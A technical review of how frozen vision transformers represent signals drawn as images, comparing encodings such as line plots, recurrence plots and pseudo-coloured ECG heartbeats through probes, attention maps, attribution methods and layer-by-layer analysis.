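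The meaning of these transfer scores also depends on the procedure. Sooraj and colleagues write that they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on features from a different chart type. If they gave line charts to the network trained on bar charts and fitted a new classifier to its features, a low score means that the network extracts little usable information from line charts. If they instead moved one classifier between two networks, the score could be low just because the networks use different coordinates. SVG-World avoids this ambiguity by using one frozen model and one fixed probe.

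They also summarise each dataset with a sensitivity index, which is one minus the average accuracy across chart types, and report that it tends to be higher for datasets with more classes. Some of this is built into the index, because a classifier that guesses among equally common classes scores 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten. On the Beef dataset the index was 0.81, but the best chart type reached only 20% accuracy to begin with, so there was little accuracy to transfer.

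Another way to test whether two representations contain different information is to join their vectors end to end and train a single probe on the result. Roschmann and colleagues did this with frozen models. CLIP alone reached 81.6% accuracy, and joining its vectors with those from Mantis, a model built specifically for signals, raised this to 83.1%. But joining CLIP's vectors with those from DINOv3, which received the same grey images, also raised accuracy, to 82.2%. A study of two encodings would need a similar control, such as joining the vectors for two line widths of the same plot.

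### Which layers give the best probes

When signals are drawn as images, classifiers often work best on layers in the middle of the network. Roschmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer of three frozen models and compared average accuracy over 128 datasets. The best layers were 40% to 70% of the way through the models: layer 14 of 33 in CLIP, 12 of 28 in SigLIP 2 and 17 of 25 in DINOv3. These layers also had the highest or second-highest intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent numbers describe the variation among nearby points. Across layers, accuracy and intrinsic dimension had an average correlation of 0.70. These results all come from one encoding, a grey image of stacked signal segments, so they don't show whether a line plot would have the same best layer.

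The late decline probably occurs because these images look different from the pretraining photographs. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 11 image datasets with a base-size vision transformer pretrained to classify photographs. They trained probes on the class token at every layer. The last layers gave the best results on flower photographs, but on drawings and heavily distorted photographs accuracy peaked earlier and then fell. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, the last layers gave the best results on all of them.

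They had no direct measure of how much each dataset differed from the pretraining photographs, so they ordered the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This makes it hard to separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of difficult tasks. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), from the same group, ran a cleaner test in a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained probes on 15 frozen models using ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, then tested the probes on distorted versions. As the distortion became more severe, the best-performing probes came from earlier in the models.

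This is a form of cross-encoding transfer by depth, with the clean and distorted photographs as the two encodings. It suggests that a probe for one drawing of a heartbeat might transfer best from a middle layer, where the model is less specialised for its pretraining task than in later layers. But in the experiment by Karki and colleagues with photographs and written words, transfer in CLIP improved noticeably only in the last tenth of the network. A distorted photograph keeps most of its shapes, whereas a photograph and a word share little except their meaning, which may be available only in the late layers. Two plots of the same signal could resemble either case.

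Across the 18 datasets in the larger study, the best probing location was still most often in the last layer. One exception was Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings that is perhaps the dataset closest to a plotted signal. With the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, a probe on the last block's output classified 59.6% of these drawings correctly, while a probe at the best location classified 68.0%. The researchers chose that location by its test accuracy, so the 8.4-point gain is an upper limit. They also report that choosing the best location helped more on datasets where the standard probe made more errors (a rank correlation of 0.87). This is partly unavoidable, because a probe with 99.7% accuracy can improve by at most 0.3 points.

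The best location for a probe is often inside a block rather than at its output. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, it was the middle of the feed-forward step, just after the nonlinear function. The random-feature effect may again be part of the reason, since the vector there is nonlinear and longer (3,072 entries instead of 768 in a base-size model), which gives a linear probe more functions to combine. A fair comparison between encodings has to probe the same place in the block for both.

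The ridge penalty can also distort comparisons between layers. Multiplying all the vectors by c has the same effect on the predictions as dividing α by c². If the vectors double in length between two layers, a fixed α is four times weaker at the later one, and accuracy may rise for that reason alone. In SVG-World, the features of untrained models had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of pretrained ones. For the untrained DINOv3's class token, choosing α by cross-validation instead of fixing it doubled R² from 0.33 to 0.66. Choosing α separately for each encoding and layer avoids the problem, as does first rescaling every entry to the same variance, which Odonnat and colleagues did in the larger study.

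### The same images in colour and in grey

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* comes closer to a layer-by-layer comparison of paired renderings. It uses photographs and pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with a typical colour, such as yellow for bananas. The researchers gave five frozen models every image in colour and in grey, evening out the brightness levels in the grey version. At each layer, they trained separate probes on the two versions to predict the object's typical colour. They tested each probe only on kinds of object that were absent from its training data.

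At the best layer, the probes' accuracy on grey images was 40% to 44%, 33 to 40 points lower than on colour images but well above the 14% from always choosing the most common colour. To check that the grey images didn't reveal the original colours, the researchers used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. From grey copies of these, probes could predict the object's typical colour but not the original one. Their predictions therefore depended on the kind of object, or on features that go with it.

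Similarly, a probe on plain heartbeat traces might predict which colour band the end of the T wave would fall in, because the band depends on the QT interval. Equal accuracy for plain and coloured drawings therefore wouldn't show that the model gets the answer the same way from both. The study also has no transfer test, so it can't show whether the colour and grey probes use the same directions.

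For grey images, the accuracy of the colour probes fell in the last layers of MAE and, to a lesser extent, SigLIP and DINOv2, while probes for the kind of object kept improving over the same layers in some of the models. A late fall in one probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence of a general loss of information, and a study should track several properties of the signal, such as heart rate and spike height as well as the QT interval.

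Information that a linear probe can't detect may still be present. The colour study also tested the image network inside mPLUG-Owl, a model that answers questions about pictures. After the full model was trained, a linear probe on the image network's output was much less accurate at identifying objects. Accuracy rose substantially again when the probe was applied after the module that passes this output to the language model. The image network's output therefore still contained information about the objects, in a form that later nonlinear steps could use.

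In a standard vision transformer, the same can happen at any layer before the last. After the last block, only a normalisation and a linear output layer remain, so if no linear probe can predict the risk label from the normalised class token, no linear output layer on that frozen model can either.

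## What does comparing attention maps add?

Similarity scores and probes use the vectors that a layer produces. Attention weights show how much each token takes from every other token, which is part of how the layer produces those vectors. Because each patch token has a place in the image, a researcher can draw the weights as a map over the heartbeat and compare the maps for two encodings.

### From weights to a layer profile

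In each attention head, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. With q for the class token's query and kᵢ for the key of token i, the class token's attention weight on token i is

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of a key (64 in the base-size model) and the sum runs over all 197 tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then gives the class token the weighted sum of the values, Σ aᵢvᵢ.

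To compare two encodings:

1. Run both drawings of a heartbeat through the same frozen model and record the class token's weights in every layer and head.
2. Average the twelve heads in each layer, or keep them separate.
3. Drop the class token's weight on itself and rescale the 196 patch weights to sum to 1.
4. Score the similarity of the two maps at each layer, then average over heartbeats.

*Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) points out that heads in different layers have no natural correspondence, so comparing them requires searching for the best match. This problem doesn't arise when comparing two drawings in the same layer of one frozen model, because each head uses the same weights for both. For example, head 5 of layer 8 can be compared directly with itself. Comparing heads separately is safer than averaging them. If one head attends to the spike in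 the plain trace and to the T wave in the coloured one, and another head does the reverse, the two drawings can have identical average maps.

One suitable score is the Spearman correlation of the 196 weights. Another is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two maps as probability distributions P and Q with average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that put weight on entirely different patches. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) uses it to compare the head-averaged attention of language models layer by layer. The paper judges whether a value is high by comparing it with the divergence between two models that differ only slightly in their training. For heartbeats, the divergence between plots of the same heartbeat drawn with two line widths could again serve as the reference.

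When most of the image is blank, Spearman correlation can be high even if the two attention maps rank the trace patches differently. Suppose the trace crosses 40 patches, which all receive more attention than the 156 blank ones under both encodings. If the second encoding reverses the order of the 40 but leaves the blank patches in the same order, the correlation is still 0.98. A researcher should therefore also compute the correlation over the trace patches alone.

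### The same moment in the same patch

These scores compare patch 87 in one image with patch 87 in the other, which makes sense only if both patches show the same moment of the signal. The plain trace and its coloured copy meet this condition.

Patches at the same position in a line plot and a recurrence plot contain different information about the signal. If 700 milliseconds of signal fill the width of a line plot, each of the 14 columns of patches covers 50 milliseconds. The patch in row 3, column 9 contains any part of the trace at that height between 400 and 450 milliseconds. In a recurrence plot, time runs down as well as across, so the patch in the same place compares that stretch of signal with the one between 100 and 150 milliseconds. Equal attention to both patches would therefore have no particular meaning.

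A line plot and a spectrogram with the same time axis fall in between. Their rows mean different things but their columns match, so a researcher could add up the weights in each column and compare the 14 totals.

### Attention gathers on a few background patches

Even when the images line up, a patch that receives a lot of attention may contain nothing of interest. Chai, Cui and Wu (2026), in *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?*, mapped the class token's attention in seven frozen base-size vision transformers, averaging over the heads. In CLIP and the similarly trained OpenCLIP, the five most attended patches held 4% to 5% of the patch attention at the first layer and 35% to 52% at the last, compared with the 2.6% they would hold if all patches were weighted equally. From the seventh layer on, the strongest attention in these two models went to isolated patches, mostly in the background. In the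 other five models, attention first concentrated on the whole object and then narrowed to parts of it, such as a cat's head.

This concentration can dominate a comparison. Suppose five background patches hold 52% of the attention under each encoding. In one case, the five patches are the same under both encodings, but the remaining attention covers one half of the other patches under A and the other half under B. In a second case, the five patches differ between the encodings, but the remaining attention is identical.

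| Five background patches | Remaining attention | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Entirely different | 0.48 | −0.81 |
| Different | Identical | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Maps that agree about the signal are slightly less similar under Jensen-Shannon divergence than maps that disagree about it completely. Spearman correlation does better here because it isn't affected by how large the top weights are. Recomputing both scores without the most attended background patches would show how much the scores depend on those patches.

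Two maps can share these patches regardless of what the images show. *Tango* (2026) reports that some of the tokens that collect attention in SigLIP sit at the same positions for every input, and attributes this to unusually large position vectors. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues averaged class-token maps over 5,000 photographs. In the later layers of CLIP and of a model trained on labelled photographs, they found sparse patterns that repeated across heads and layers and seemed to have no spatial meaning. Comparing maps from mismatched heartbeats again gives a baseline for this kind of agreement.

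The encoding can also change which patch tokens have unusually long vectors. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some patch tokens in large models grow to about ten times the usual length, and that these tend to appear where a patch looks like its neighbours. A linear probe recovered the position of only 22.8% of them, compared with 41.7% of ordinary patch tokens, but they were much better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy with one such token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

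A plain heartbeat trace has many redundant patches because most of the image is white. Colouring the area under the trace changes which patches are blank, so it could move the storage to other patches. The two attention maps could then differ even if the model uses the T wave in the same way for both images.

The cause may also lie several layers before the concentration appears. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, followed 100 photographs through the 24 blocks of DINOv2-L. They picked out the background patches that received more of the class token's final attention than any patch containing part of an object. Around blocks 13 to 15, these patches began to receive unusually large amounts of information from the class token. Their vectors grew much longer around block 17, and the class token's attention concentrated on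 them only around blocks 18 to 20.

To test whether the early step caused the later ones, Ma and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to the class token. The average length of the affected vectors fell from 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's attention fell from 28.6% to 11.5%. So when the class token attends to a blank patch, it may partly be retrieving information it held a few blocks earlier. A difference between two encodings' maps at block 19 could have begun at block 14.

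Vector length alone doesn't reliably identify these patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found patches in DINOv2-L that dominated the attention map but didn't have unusually long output vectors. This finding may depend on where length is measured, because Ma and colleagues report that the vectors become much shorter in that model's last block. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found long vectors in some smaller models, including the base-size OpenCLIP, but not in the base-size DINOv2. A study should therefore measure how concentrated attention is for its own model and drawings.

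Attention maps in neighbouring layers also tend to be similar. In *Skip-Attention*, Venkataramanan, Ghodrati and colleagues (2023) report cosine similarities of up to 0.97 between the class-token maps of adjacent layers in a very small vision transformer. So if the two encodings' maps differ in each of the last three layers, those differences are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

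### What register tokens change

To give the model somewhere else to store this information, Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which start out the same for every image and which the model discards at the output. The unusually long patch vectors disappeared and the attention maps became smoother, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same or rose slightly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

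A cleaner attention map is not necessarily more informative. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that registers move the concentration of attention away from the background patches but don't eliminate it. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested how this affects the output of four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last attention step, they let the class token take information only from patches, then used CKA to compare the result with the normal output. The two were almost the same in the small and base-size models. They were very different in the two larger models, so the smooth map over the patches showed almost nothing about what the class token received. For one image in the largest model, the cosine similarity between the two outputs was −0.009.

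Rescaling the patch weights to sum to 1 hides how much attention goes to other tokens. If 80% of the attention goes to registers, the map describes only the remaining 20%. The total weight on patches, on registers and on the class token itself should appear beside the map for each encoding.

### Do attention weights explain the output?

The best-known dispute about this concerns text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single attention step. They compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output after deleting the word. The rank correlations were weak, at about 0.37 and 0.30 for film reviews. They could also often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, they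 moved the attention from "waste" to other words, including "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. They argue that in such cases neither set of weights can be the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They also object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that had learned to compute them. On two news datasets, replacing the weights with equal ones barely affected accuracy, so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

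In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the trained networks' weights on a simpler model that processes each word separately. For identifying diabetes from hospital notes, this model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.75 with the trained weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights trained to look different while giving similar predictions. The trained weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless found the weak correlations convincing. Those correlations matter more for comparing encodings, because the comparison depends on the order of the patches.

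That order can mislead because attention multiplies each patch's weight by its value vector. For one head in the last layer, ignoring the steps after it, patch i contributes aᵢ(u · vᵢ) to a category's score, where aᵢ is the patch's attention weight, vᵢ is its value vector, and u is the direction in the value vectors that raises the score. A patch with a weight of 0.50 and u · v = 0.01 contributes 0.005, while a patch with a weight of 0.10 and u · v = 1 contributes 0.10, twenty times as much.

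Experiments with images give similar results. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests rankings of the 196 patches in a vision transformer by removing the patches one by one, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. With a good ranking, the prediction fails quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the difference between the two curves is large. On ImageNet photographs, this difference was 0.27 for attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, and 0.34 to 0.38 for three methods that measure effects on the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing an image token that collects attention changes a vision-language model's attention map but barely changes its answers.

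A difference between two encodings' attention maps shows that the model routes information differently for each, but not necessarily that it relies on different parts of the heartbeat.

### Ranking image regions by their effect

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input affects a particular output, for example by hiding a patch or computing a gradient. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention instead to find out which inputs mattered. One reason here is that attention gives a map for every layer, while attribution to pixels usually gives one for the whole network.

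*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable for every family of vision transformer. If only one method shows a difference between two encodings, the difference may come from the method rather than the encodings.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a procedure for detecting shortcuts by comparing attribution maps across a whole dataset. Shortcuts are cues that accompany a label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. OSCAR compares three models: the one under suspicion, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as a person's sex.

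For each model, OSCAR divides every attribution map into the same regions, averages the attribution within each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all images. This gives one list of ranks per model, which OSCAR correlates with the others. Using ranks removes differences in scale between the maps. The main score is a partial correlation, which measures how far models A and B agree beyond what their agreement with the balanced model C explains:

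ρ_AB·C = (ρ_AB − ρ_AC ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AC²)(1 − ρ_BC²))

In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair from photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlation with the gender model was 0.96. It fell as they added more blond men and non-blond women to the training data, and eventually became negative. A probe could predict gender almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer even when the training data were balanced, so OSCAR revealed a change in the network's behaviour that was barely visible in the probe's results. Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but a vision transformer showed similar patterns.

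The same procedure could compare encodings by using one model and two drawings instead of different models. It again requires aligned images, and fixed regions could be a problem because the T wave ends at different places in different heartbeats. A median over all beats would then mix the end of the T wave in some beats with blank paper in others. Achara and colleagues used regions from an anatomical atlas for brain scans. The equivalent for an ECG would be regions that follow the spike and the T wave in each beat.

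Partial correlation can also be negative even when the two encodings rank the regions in broadly the same order. If two rankings correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with a third, their partial correlation controlling for the third is (0.5 − 0.64)/0.36, or −0.39. The ordinary correlation should therefore always appear beside the partial one.

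## Which property of an encoding changes the model's behaviour?

Two encodings of a signal usually differ in several ways. Suppose a frozen model represents a line plot and a recurrence plot similarly at layer 4 but differently at layer 10. The difference at layer 10 could come from where each moment appears in the image, how neighbouring pixels relate, how closely the image resembles a photograph, or what information each encoding loses. The layer profile could look the same in every case, so a researcher needs pairs of encodings that differ in only one property.

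| Property | Line plot and recurrence plot | Plain and coloured heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry: where each moment appears | Different | Same |
| Colour | Can be the same | Different |
| Local structure: how neighbouring pixels relate | Different | Different in the filled area |
| Likeness to photographs | May differ | May differ |
| Information | The recurrence plot loses some | The colours bring in a risk threshold |

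A similarity score can't separate these causes, and it doesn't reliably show how much they matter. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compares eight frozen vision transformers on 8,000 photographs of hands. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88 but differed in probe accuracy, while SigLIP 2 and CLIP had the lowest CKA, 0.41, and were equally accurate. Across all 28 pairs of models, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in accuracy was 0.03. The paper compares models rather than encodings, but the similarity between two encodings could be just as uninformative about behaviour.

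### Does it help to look like a photograph?

Most pretrained vision models learned from photographs, so an encoding might work better if its images resemble photographs. Alpay and Başaran (2026) tested this idea in *Naturalness Predicts but Does Not Cause Transferability in Image Encodings*. They used WorldStream, a collection of 299 public data series in nine families, such as weather, earthquakes, exchange rates and solar wind. They cut the series into 3,143 windows of 192 values and rescaled each window to mean 0 and variance 1, leaving only its shape. The task was to identify each window's family.

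They drew every window with the same colour map and passed the images through four frozen vision transformers and two frozen convolutional networks. For each model and encoding, they trained a linear classifier on the model's features and tested it on the latest part of each series. A classifier that always guessed one of the most common families would be right 13.5% of the time.

To measure likeness to photographs, they used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). This passes two sets of images through Inception, a convolutional network, and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the resulting vectors:

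FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The table shows each encoding's FID from 2,000 photographs and its accuracy averaged over the six models. The last row shows an encoder that Alpay and Başaran built for the study.

| Encoding | FID | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Markov transition field | 257 | 57.7% |
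| Gramian angular field, summed | 268 | 65.3% |
| Gramian angular field, difference | 268 | 65.3% |
| Line plot | 269 | 70.9% |
| Recurrence plot | 289 | 66.6% |
| Spectrogram | 294 | 55.3% |
| Spectral encoder, eight versions | 344 to 444 | 17.9% to 20.6% |

Alpay and Başaran report a Spearman correlation of −0.72 between FID and accuracy, and conclude that likeness to photographs predicts accuracy well. But this correlation comes almost entirely from the spectral encoder. They say it covers seven encodings and six models, which would be 42 points, but their results give −0.72 only if each of the eight versions of the spectral encoder counts separately. That encoder then supplies 48 of 84 points. If the spectral encoder is represented only by the version designed to match photographs, the correlation is −0.36. Among the six standard encodings, it is 0.03.

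FID is therefore of little use here for choosing between a line plot and a Gramian angular field. The Markov transition field was the most similar to photographs by this measure but had the second-lowest accuracy. The best encoding also depended on the model. The line plot had the highest accuracy in all four vision transformers and in ConvNeXt-L, one of the two convolutional networks. In the other, ResNet-50, the recurrence plot was more accurate than the line plot (66.7% against 64.3%).

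Fine-tuning removed most of the differences among the standard encodings. With a frozen base-size vision transformer, accuracy was 72.5% for the line plot, 65.8% for the recurrence plot and 65.2% for the summed Gramian field. When Alpay and Başaran fine-tuned the whole network on each encoding, these rose to 75.6%, 75.2% and 73.7%. The three kinds of image must therefore contain similar amounts of usable information about the task, and the frozen model was better at extracting it from line plots. A large gap between encodings in a layer comparison of the frozen model could result more from the pretraining than from what the encodings keep.

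### Changing the spectrum without changing the signal

Any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The power spectrum shows how strength varies with frequency. In photographs, power falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is frequency. If pretrained models are tuned to this pattern, images that follow it might work better.

The spectral encoder tests this directly. It multiplies the 192 values x by a fixed matrix Q to get 2,048 coefficients, one for each of 2,048 waves that extend across the whole image:

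c = Qx

coefficient of wave m = c_m × |f_m|^(−β/2)

The sum of the waves then becomes an image. On average, power falls off as 1/f^β, so β controls the spectrum while the encoded signal stays the same. The signal can also be recovered from the image. At β = 2, the typical error is about 0.02% of the signal's peak value.

Alpay and Başaran varied β from 0 to 4. FID was lowest near the β value for photographs, as they expected, but accuracy hardly changed and did not exceed 23.6% in any model. Fine-tuning helped only slightly, and accuracy still reached at most 26.6%. An image can therefore contain the whole signal and still be nearly useless to a pretrained model, so two encodings that carry the same information may not produce the same behaviour.

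They also conclude that a natural spectrum doesn't cause higher accuracy. The experiment supports this only for an encoder that the models could barely use. If a model can't extract the signal because each value is spread over the whole image, making the spectrum more natural may not help, even if it would help with a readable image. The sweep's images were also less like photographs than the standard encodings, with a lowest FID of 344 compared with values below 295 for all the standard encodings. A more informative test would keep the phases of a recurrence plot and change only the strengths of its waves. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that their conclusion doesn't extend to encoders that combine a natural spectrum with a local layout.

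### Is local structure the cause?

In a second experiment, Alpay and Başaran did the reverse, randomising the phases of a growing fraction of the waves in recurrence plots and Gramian fields. This preserves the power spectrum but breaks up edges, lines and blocks. With all the phases randomised, accuracy on recurrence plots fell from 67.1% to 56.5%. FID worsened as accuracy fell, and the two had a Pearson correlation of −0.89 across the experiment.

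They conclude that local structure is the cause, because the standard encodings put related values near each other, where the models can use them, and the spectral encoder does not. The fall of 10.6 points is good evidence that local structure matters, but it is too small to explain the spectral encoder's failure. Destroying the local structure of recurrence plots closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and the spectral encoder. The scrambled plots still scored about 36 points higher than the spectral encoder, and slightly higher than the average for intact spectrograms. The correlation of −0.89 between FID and accuracy shows that one tended to fall as the other rose, but it does not measure how much either changed.

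The remaining accuracy may come from the spectrum itself. The recurrence plot of a slowly changing temperature has large patches, while that of a jittery exchange rate has fine specks. Phase scrambling moves the patches and specks but preserves the typical coarseness of the image, which a model could use to tell the two families apart. The spectral encoder removes this cue because β sets the average spectrum and the signal has little effect on it, so both signals produce similar cloud-like images.

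On this account, differences in spectrum between signals may matter a lot even if the average spectrum matters little. Training a classifier on only the power spectrum of each recurrence plot would test this. If it reached about 56%, the spectrum alone would be enough to explain the accuracy on scrambled images. However, if Alpay and Başaran shifted the phases of every image by the same random amounts, the scrambled images would still differ in phase, and a classifier could use those differences too.

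Which property matters probably depends on the task. Coarseness may be enough to distinguish weather from exchange rates, but the QT interval depends on where one bump ends, and scrambling would destroy that information. WorldStream measures only final accuracy, so it can't show at which layer a model stops being able to use a scrambled image.

### One heartbeat with and without colour

The coloured-heartbeat studies hold the geometry fixed. Hutchinson and colleagues trained their plain and coloured copies of ResNet-18 on the same heartbeats with the same random seed. They tested both on 8,217 heartbeats from 873 people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Of these, 125 heartbeats from 17 people were at risk.

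The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen risky beat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.903 with colour and 0.719 without. The network with colour detected 85 of the 125 risky beats and the one without detected 23, with similar false alarm rates. At a follow-up visit, the AUC was 0.914 with colour and 0.720 without.

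The follow-up used the same two trained networks on largely the same people, so the agreement between visits shows that each network's scores are stable over time, but not how much of the difference comes from colour and how much from chance in training. To measure that, the researchers would need to train several networks on each encoding.

Hutchinson and colleagues also compared eight attribution methods. To measure faithfulness, they altered the regions each method marked as important and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. Colour seemed to improve faithfulness greatly. For occlusion, which hides parts of the image in turn, median faithfulness was 0.82 with colour and −0.63 without it.

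Most of that advantage came from the predictions. Altering an important region can lower a predicted risk of 0.95 much further than a predicted risk of 0.05. Among the coloured beats, faithfulness and predicted risk had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96. When Hutchinson and colleagues kept only the 20 risky beats that both networks had classified correctly, the advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. Any comparison of the evidence used under two encodings has the same problem and should be repeated on signals with similar outputs.

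Two other advantages remained after this check for six of seven methods. The maps were more stable under small changes to the image, and they concentrated more on the QT region. The greater concentration is hard to interpret because the colour is itself in the QT region. Integrated Gradients, for instance, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between that pixel and a baseline image. A coloured fill makes more pixels in the QT region differ from the baseline, so the map can shift towards them even if the network's use of the T wave hasn't changed. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the colouring may partly explain where the maps concentrate.

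Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a network's last convolutional layer, had a median faithfulness of only 0.003 even with colour. A suggested explanation is that its map is too coarse for a thin trace. Sooraj and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare what networks attend to in different chart types, so the low score is a reason for caution about their maps too.

### Does colour add information?

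Whether Hutchinson and colleagues are right that colour adds no information depends on what counts as the signal. The colours depend on heart rate as well as the beat's shape, and a picture of one beat may not show the rate.

The colour rule comes from *Pseudo-colouring an ECG enables lay people to detect QT-interval prolongation* (Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues, 2020). The rule uses the heart rate calculated from the recording to place the dark orange band at the risk threshold.

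Two of the recordings in that study had a QT interval of 445 milliseconds. One, at 46 beats per minute, was below the risk threshold, and the other, at 81, was above it. A network that measured the interval perfectly but had no information about heart rate couldn't identify the risky one. The colours would distinguish them, because the T wave ends in a warmer band in the second recording.

A plain single-beat image might still reveal the heart rate. The images Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi used run from one spike to the next, so the time between spikes gives the rate if the time scale is visible. On a standard grid of 40-millisecond squares, one beat spans 25 squares at 60 beats per minute and about 17 at 90. If each beat filled an image 224 pixels wide, the squares would be about 9 and 13 pixels across, a difference a network could in principle detect. Hutchinson and colleagues drew their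 traces on a grid but don't say how much of the heart's cycle each image covers. Even a full cycle gives only the rate for that beat, which can differ from the rate for the whole recording.

Alahmadi and Hasan (2025) provide some evidence in *Human-Like Visual Computing Advances Explainability and Few-Shot Learning in Deep Neural Networks* on whether heart rate explains the benefit of colour. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 to classify single beats and ten-second strips, in which the spacing of the beats shows the heart rate. For each class, they averaged the network's vectors for one or five examples into a prototype, then assigned each new image to the class with the nearest prototype.

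| Examples per class | Image | Accuracy without colour | Accuracy with colour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Single beat | 87.3% | 92.2% | 4.8 points |
| 5 | Ten-second strip | 93.7% | 98.1% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | Single beat | 80.7% | 89.0% | 8.4 points |
| 1 | Ten-second strip | 87.3% | 96.6% | 9.3 points |

If colour helped mainly by supplying a missing heart rate, it should help much less on strips, where the spacing is visible. The gains were about the same, so the missing rate is unlikely to be the main explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a network may not be able to work out the rate from the spacing. The strips also repeat the coloured pattern several times, which could make it easier to use.

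In a later version of the method, colour adds information. Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues (2023) set each patient's threshold using a recording made before that patient took a drug, so the colours cannot be worked out from the current recording alone.

### How much of the answer is in the colours?

Even if the colours can be calculated from the trace, they make the answer much easier to find, because the network only has to detect whether the T wave extends into the warm bands.

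A program with no neural network can do this. Alahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting an Understanding of Human Visual Perception to Facilitate Human-Machine Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2021), proposed measuring the amount of warm colour under the trace instead of locating the end of the T wave. This works because the T wave usually has the largest area of any part of the beat. *An explainable algorithm for detecting drug-induced QT-prolongation* (Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues, 2021) tested a more developed set of rules on 5,050 ECGs and reported an AUC of 0.98.

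Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi are more direct about this than Hutchinson and colleagues. In the companion vision-language study, they describe the colouring as a rendering of the labelling rule and say that the model is reading the answer rather than inferring it. Their probes, which combined image vectors from BiomedCLIP's frozen vision transformer with a few text-matching scores, reached an AUC of 0.955 with colour and 0.888 without.

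They also checked whether the benefit came from the image or from prompts that mentioned colour:

| | Coloured image | Plain image |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts mention colour | 0.955 | 0.888 |
| Prompts don't mention colour | 0.956 | 0.889 |

Mentioning colour made no difference, so the whole gain came from the image. A test without a trained probe gave a weaker result in the same direction. The researchers had the model match each image to either "orange/red" or "blue/green" T waves. On coloured images, it classified 175 of the 181 risky beats correctly but only 972 of the 4,854 safe ones. On plain images, it classified every beat as risky. The frozen model therefore detects some colour information, but not enough to classify the beats well without a trained probe.

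The size of the gain is less certain because the two sets of images weren't fully paired. The study also split images into training and test folds by class, with no mention of keeping each person's beats in the same fold. The underlying trial had only 22 people, so a probe could have scored higher by using features specific to people in its training data, and this could have helped one encoding more than the other.

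None of the coloured-heartbeat studies compares the two drawings layer by layer, so it is unknown whether the model detects the amount of warm colour in its first few blocks or relates colour to the shape of the T wave much later. Detecting the amount of warm colour would require little more than averaging over patches. The share of warm-coloured pixels in each image would therefore be a useful baseline. If it predicts risk as well as the vectors from layer 3 do, there is no need to suppose that layer 3 represents anything more about the heartbeat.

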